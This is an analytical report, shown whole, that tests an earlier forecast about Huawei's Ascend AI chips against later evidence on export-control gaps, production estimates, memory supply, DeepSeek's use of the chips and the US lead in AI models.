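The reported fine gives a rough indication of how much TSMC sold. According to TechSpot, a penalty can reach twice the value of the transactions. Applied Materials paid that maximum, on shipments worth about $126 million. By the same rule, a fine of $1 billion would require sales of at least $500 million, which is $250 a die if TSMC made 2 million and about $170 if it made 2.9 million. Choosing between the two counts would require knowing what TSMC charged, but the fine suggests that officials were considering a very large order.

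Allen hoped that the Foundry Rule of January 2025 would make it impossible for Huawei to use TSMC in this way again. The House committee's April 2026 report identified a gap in the rule. A Chinese designer that the bureau has not approved can still order chips from advanced factories if the chips have fewer than 30 billion transistors, or if they omit HBM and stay below a separate limit. The committee argued that some of these chips could still exceed the performance limits. There was also doubt about whether the whole rule was still in force. In May 2025 the bureau said it would not enforce a related Biden-era regulation, the AI Diffusion Rule. Moolenaar wrote in August 2026 that this had left it unclear whether a manufacturer could send unpackaged advanced dies to an unapproved designer outside China without the required checks. He added that much of the industry already seemed to assume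 that this was not allowed.

### SiEn, Pensun and SMIC's tools

The US government added SiEn and Pensun to its Entity List while, according to Allen's sources, they were still negotiating the sale of their tools to SMIC. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Additions and Modifications to the Entity List* (2024), effective on 2 December 2024, lists them as Si'En Qingdao and Shenzhen Pengxinxu Technology. "Pengxinxu" is the romanized form of the Chinese name Allen gives for Pensun. The bureau listed both companies, along with another chipmaker, SwaySure, for posing "a significant risk of contributing to the efforts of Huawei" to help China make its own advanced chips.

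This supports part of the sources' account, because the bureau evidently saw a connection to Huawei that the two companies had denied. But the bureau did not mention a sale of tools to SMIC in its stated reasons. In the same notice, it listed a SMIC research company in Shanghai and a chip technology centre in Beijing because they had acquired, or tried to acquire, American tools that might support advanced production at other listed companies' plants. It made no such allegation against SiEn or Pensun. This is only weak evidence against the transfer, since the bureau published the notice before the sale was supposedly completed.

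The listing could not remove tools already in China, and it may even have encouraged the sale. It made American spare parts and new machines much harder for SiEn and Pensun to get, which would have made their idle tools less useful. Moving American tools from one listed company to another without a licence would break US rules, but as Allen pointed out, SMIC was already breaking them by making 7 nm chips with American equipment.

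There is independent evidence that SiEn and Pensun (Pengxinxu) had plenty of tools. In October 2025 the House committee published an investigation of five large toolmakers' sales to China. ARY News' *US lawmakers call for broader ban on chipmaking tool sales to China* reports that SwaySure, Pengxinxu and SiEn had become major customers of the toolmakers and were of particular security concern. This fits the strategy that one of Allen's sources described as "buy everything you can, while you can". It does not show that the companies resold the equipment.

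The sources' account is less clear about how the third seller, Huawei's plant in Dongguan, could legally buy restricted American tools. Huawei had been on the Entity List since 2019, so SiEn and Pensun's promise to make only less advanced chips does not explain those purchases. The plant may have belonged to a separate company that was not on the list, but Allen does not say so.

Later growth in SMIC's output would not prove that the transfer took place, because SMIC had other ways to get equipment. According to the House Select Committee on China's *Selling the Forges of the Future*, the US government continued to license sales of chipmaking tools to SMIC after adding it to the Entity List in 2020. The Applied Materials case concerned 56 unlawful shipments to SMIC. Arnold & Porter's *BIS Announces $252.5 Million Settlement with Applied Materials over Alleged Unauthorized Reexports* (2026)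 says the settlement covered the company and its Korean subsidiary, so the equipment came from a manufacturer abroad rather than from second-hand sales within China. The House committee's April 2026 report also cites a *Financial Times* article about Chinese factories upgrading older ASML lithography machines with parts from the secondary market.

American officials would struggle to check SMIC's factory. The April report quotes a letter in which members of the House explain that inspections need the Chinese authorities' permission, can take weeks or months to arrange, and are escorted by Chinese security personnel. Anyone who can get an Ascend chip can look for TSMC's die inside it, but few outsiders can see which machines are in SN2 or where they came from. The TSMC route is therefore well established, though the exact number of dies is not. The claim that SMIC bought SiEn's and Pensun's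 tools still rests on Allen's unnamed sources.

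## Estimates of chips made and evidence of their use since March 2025

Published estimates of how many Ascend chips Huawei made in 2025 differ by a factor of four. The lowest came from Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, who told Congress that Huawei could make only 200,000 that year, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Says Export Controls to Keep Huawei AI Output Limited in 2025* (2025). Gulf News' *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China* gives higher figures, which Bloomberg got from people familiar with Huawei's plans. The two highest estimates are from SemiAnalysis and Epoch AI.

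| Source | Date | Basis | What it counts | Figure for 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kessler, in Bloomberg Law | June 2025 | Testimony, with no method given | Ascends that Huawei could make | 200,000 |
| Bloomberg's sources, in Gulf News | September 2025 | Unnamed people describing Huawei's plans | 910Cs, and separately all Ascend dies, including inventory | About 300,000 910Cs; up to 1 million dies |
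| Patel and colleagues | September 2025 | SemiAnalysis's own supply-chain data and forecasts | Ascends with TSMC or SMIC dies | 805,000, of which 653,000 are 910Cs |
| Epoch AI | September 2026 | An estimate whose derivation Epoch does not explain | Ascends produced | 800,000 |

Different definitions may explain part of the gap, though this is inference. The 300,000 910Cs in Bloomberg's figure would use 600,000 dies. If the remaining 400,000 dies went into 910Bs, Huawei would have made 700,000 Ascends, not far below the two highest estimates. The sources' plan for 2026 adds up in the same way, since 600,000 910Cs with two dies each and 100,000 of a newer chip with four would use exactly the 1.6 million dies they gave for that year. But the estimates still disagree, because Patel and colleagues count more than twice as many 910Cs, and their total implies about 1.46 million dies.

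Kessler's figure of 200,000 is harder to reconcile. It matches the number of 910Cs that Huawei had told customers it could sell by the end of the year, which excluded about 100,000 reserved mainly for Huawei's own cloud business. Kessler might have been relying on that number, or he might have counted only chips with SMIC dies. He also spoke in June, and Bloomberg's sources said that Huawei's output improved meaningfully over the summer. Patel and colleagues thought 200,000 was far too low.

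The SemiAnalysis and Epoch estimates match closely, but they are not fully independent. Epoch takes its figures for Chinese memory production from SemiAnalysis, and both start from the same stockpile of 13 million HBM stacks. McGuire, in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, a December 2025 analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, attributes to SemiAnalysis an estimate of 200,000 to 300,000 finished chips for 2025. The September article by Patel and colleagues gives 250,000 to 300,000 as the number of 910Cs that Chinese-made memory could support in 2026, so McGuire may have confused the two years. He also treated 800,000 as an aggressive assumption, double the highest public estimate, although SemiAnalysis had published an estimate of 805,000 three months earlier.

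### SMIC's share

Even an exact count of Ascends would not show how many dies SMIC had made, because Huawei also used dies from TSMC. Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascends in 2024, mostly 910Bs, and 805,000 in 2025. Those chips contain roughly 2 million dies. If a quarter of the chips failed in packaging, Huawei would have needed about 2.6 million. SemiAnalysis thinks TSMC made more than 2.9 million, which would have been enough for all of the chips, although Patel and colleagues say that SMIC made some of the dies. They expected the TSMC stock to run out by about June 2026, after which SMIC would have to make every die.

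In September 2025, Patel and colleagues forecast that SMIC's capacity at 7 nm and below would reach 45,000 wafers a month by the end of that year, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. The 2025 figure is slightly below the 50,000 that Allen's sources had reported as SMIC's target. Patel and colleagues called their estimate conservative, but it does not show what SMIC actually achieved. They also write that 20,000 wafers a month could produce "millions of Ascend die per month", but that many wafers have room for only 1.6 million dies, including defective ones.

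At the yields Allen used, a quarter of 45,000 wafers a month would still be enough for about 800,000 910Cs a year. If SMIC came close to that capacity, the supply of logic dies no longer limited Huawei's output.

### Why memory became the limit

Huawei had stockpiled enough high-bandwidth memory (HBM) for about 1.6 million 910Cs and enough TSMC dies for 1.45 million. SMIC could make more dies, but China had barely begun to make HBM. Patel and colleagues expected CXMT, China's main memory manufacturer, to produce only about 2 million HBM stacks in 2026.

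Samsung had sent 11.4 million of the stockpiled stacks directly to China. According to Patel and colleagues, 7 million of those went in the month between the announcement of the HBM controls and the compliance deadline. That was enough for 875,000 910Cs, more than all the Ascends they estimate Huawei made in 2025. This grace period appears to have done more damage than the months of warning before the announcement, which Allen had blamed.

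Patel and colleagues thought that Huawei could make more than 5 million 910Cs in 2026 if it had enough memory, but only about 300,000 without more foreign HBM. They gave inconsistent estimates of how many Ascends Huawei could have made in 2025 with enough memory, stating 1.175 million in one passage and implying nearly 1.5 million in another.

The collapse they predicted for 2026 does not seem to have happened. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascends in 2026, half of them with a different kind of memory.

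| Chip | Memory | Units in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, not HBM | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | HBM stockpiled in 2024 or smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese-made HBM | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

For the 910C, Epoch assumes that Huawei got 80 percent of the stockpile and subtracts what the company had already used, which leaves enough memory for 280,000 more chips. Epoch then adds 150,000 chips because HBM smuggled in 2025 would have spared some of the stockpile. It infers the amount of smuggling from unusually high revenue at two Samsung distributors and calls the result "highly speculative".

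The 750,000 figure, by contrast, comes from Huawei's own plan, as reported by Tom's Hardware. Epoch notes that its total matches a *Wall Street Journal* report that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million Ascends, but this is a weak check because half of the total already comes from Huawei's reported plans.

Sources also disagree about whether the 950PR uses HBM. Epoch infers that it doesn't, because its memory has half the bandwidth of the 910C's and a purported photograph shows the memory too far from the logic dies to be HBM. But Shan and Patel (2026) tested a 950PR and describe its memory as HBM in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*. If they are right, either China had more HBM than Epoch thought or Huawei would struggle to make 750,000 of these chips.

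Whatever type of memory the 950PR uses, its lower bandwidth makes the chip better suited to the first stage of answering a user, when the model processes the prompt and does many calculations for each piece of data it moves. Generating the answer requires the chip to read the model's parameters from memory repeatedly, so Huawei reserves its faster memory for the 950DT.

### Millions of chips

Allen forecast that China would have millions of Ascends within a year or two. It did not have that many after one year. *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) reports sales estimates from Epoch that come to about 1.5 million chips by the end of March 2026, including chips sold before Allen wrote. But if Epoch's production figures are right, Huawei will have made 2.3 million in 2025 and 2026 combined, and by that measure the forecast will come true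 before its outer limit of March 2027.

The total is smaller when measured in H100-equivalents. Epoch AI estimates that the 1.5 million Ascends of 2026 equal 880,000 H100s, because the 950 has about half the processing power of an H100. Cottier and Bye rate the 910C at 0.76 of an H100. If a 910B has half the processing power of a 910C and SemiAnalysis's split between the two chips is right, the Ascends of 2025 add about 550,000 H100-equivalents, for a two-year total of roughly 1.4 million.

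Epoch expects Nvidia to produce 5.9 million chips in 2026, with the computing power of 23 million H100s. Huawei's output for the year is less than 4 percent of that computing power, or 6 percent at the extremes of Epoch's uncertainty range. At that rate, Nvidia would match Huawei's two years of production in about three weeks. This does not refute Allen's forecast, which was about the number of chips, but it means Huawei could make millions of Ascends and still be far from replacing Nvidia.

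### What Chinese companies do with the chips

Allen reported that in DeepSeek's tests, the 910C achieved 60 percent of an H100's performance in inference, which means running a finished model. The chips' specifications imply 76 percent. The difference may be partly because Huawei's software, CANN, made poorer use of the hardware. Allen's industry sources thought CANN was years from being a viable alternative to Nvidia's CUDA.

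DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips, and Huawei sent engineers to help, but according to Epoch AI they could not complete a training run and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips. Training is harder than inference because thousands of chips have to exchange results constantly, so slow communication or software faults can hold up the whole run.

Huawei has since had more success with its own models. It says that it did all the initial training of openPangu-2.0-Pro, a 505-billion-parameter model, on 910Bs. Open Source For You's *Huawei Open Sources 505B openPangu AI, Drops Weights And Code* (2026) noted that this still needed validation. Tom's Hardware reports that a team led by Huawei also post-trained a 1.6-trillion-parameter DeepSeek model on a cluster of at least 1,000 910Cs. Post-training usually takes much less computing than initial training. These results show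 that Huawei can train large models on its own Ascend chips, but they are weaker evidence that outside customers can.

Huawei's chips have done better at inference. On 1 December 2026 DeepSeek said that Ascend 950 chips were already handling substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model, and released the code it used to run them. TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) gives figures from a two-hour sample. The average request contained about 98,000 tokens (fragments of text), the median wait for the first token of the answer was 277 milliseconds, and each answer then arrived at about 138 tokens a second. Most of the input was cached, so the chips could reuse earlier calculations instead of processing every token afresh. The figures do not show what share of DeepSeek's traffic ran on Ascend chips, but a demanding customer was using them in a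 commercial service less than two years after Allen's report.

Analysts disagree about what this implies for CANN. In September 2026 Epoch still considered it years behind CUDA. A month later Shan and Patel called Huawei's ecosystem "already mature and well developed" and predicted that DeepSeek would mainly use it by 2028, or even 2027. The two views are easier to reconcile if CANN is mature enough for some users but not others. DeepSeek had enough skilled engineers to write its own low-level software for Ascends. A company that wants to run existing Nvidia code with few changes may find CANN a poor substitute. DeepSeek has published much of its software, which should make the chips easier for others to use.

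Huawei does not seem to lack demand for its chips. The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026) reports that DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 950DTs in a data centre in Inner Mongolia. That is half of Epoch's estimate of 950DT production in 2026. Huawei had recently raised the chip's price by 60 percent, citing a tight supply of components. DeepSeek and other leading Chinese laboratories were still training largely on Nvidia's chips.

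In September 2026 Huawei's Eric Xu claimed that Ascends were outselling Nvidia's chips in China. According to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026), which cites The Register, he also admitted that Nvidia's market share was hard to measure and that Huawei could not meet demand even at home. The claim is plausible, but Nvidia was hardly competing, because Washington had restricted its sales for years and Beijing was pressing Chinese companies to buy domestic chips. Deng's *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China’s AI chip market* (2026) reports a TrendForce forecast that foreign suppliers' share of China's AI server market would fall from 34 percent in 2025 to 21 percent in 2026. Chinese chip suppliers as a group would have 56 percent, and chips designed by Chinese internet companies the remaining 23 percent. Huawei's gains therefore show that it can supply much of a protected market, but not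 that buyers would prefer its chips if they could choose freely.

### The million-chip cluster

Allen thought that Huawei and DeepSeek had a credible path to a cluster of a million Ascend chips. The closest thing to a physical test of this is Cottier and Bye's study of Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest in China. They used satellite images to identify four buildings with enough cooling equipment for AI chips, then estimated how much power the computers inside could use from the type, size and number of cooling units. Moving fans and what looked like water vapour suggested that some of the buildings were running.

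Researchers concluded that three buildings at Horinger were operating in November 2026, with about 105,000 910Cs and 8,000 910Bs. Together these chips have the computing power of 81,000 H100s, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000. That is about 7 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee, which is the largest in the world.

The satellite images could not show the chips, so Cottier and Bye inferred the likely models from Epoch's own sales estimates. The study therefore does not independently confirm how many Ascends Huawei has made. But the cooling equipment limits how many chips the buildings could hold, which puts Horinger at about a ninth of the million that Allen had in mind. After a broad search, Cottier and Bye found only two other Chinese sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger.

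Epoch estimates that Huawei had sold 1.5 million Ascends by the end of March 2026, so a single site with a million would also have used about two-thirds of them. According to ServerNews, Huawei now advertises an architecture that can link up to a million processors, but no cluster of that size is in operation. Because Allen's claim was conditional, the absence of such a cluster does not prove him wrong.

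### The American lead

Allen expected the United States to lead by a year or two at most. One measure of the lead is how long open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, take to match the best closed ones. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, found that the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind on 3 December 2026. Epoch AI puts the average gap since January at four months on its general capability index.

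The gap may be larger on specific skills. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured a gap of four to seven months on cybersecurity, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The gap also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found a gap of four to six months on those with public data but eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can tune a model to a public test, so the private results may be the better guide.

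All of these figures are within Allen's ceiling, but they are an imperfect measure of one country's lead over another. Some open-weight models are American, including Amazon's Ergo, which Raschka found to be 177 days behind. The comparisons also leave out unreleased models that laboratories use internally. A benchmark score does not measure how many people a company can serve. Patel and colleagues wrote in 2025 that DeepSeek was running R1 slowly for its users to save computing power.

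Chinese laboratories still train largely on Nvidia hardware, some of it abroad, so a small gap does not show that Ascends made up for the chips China could not buy. ByteDance trained its Seed models on an American company's cloud in the United States, according to Patel and colleagues. As McGuire pointed out, the export controls in December 2025 still allowed Chinese companies to rent American chips in this way, but not to own them. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), relaying the South China Morning Post, puts China's remote access to foreign computing at the equivalent of 1 million H100s in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. The 2026 figure is larger than Epoch's estimate of everything Huawei will make that year.

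American policy has also changed since Allen wrote. On 8 December 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would allow sales to China of Nvidia's H200, which has more than six times the processing power of the H20. McGuire calculated that 3 million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could otherwise make until at least 2028. Kessler told a House committee in July that very few H200s had shipped, although BIS had approved licences worth about $10 billion, according to Legis1, a congressional news service. By then BIS had not added anyone to the Entity List for eight months, so some of the enforcement Allen considered essential had stalled.
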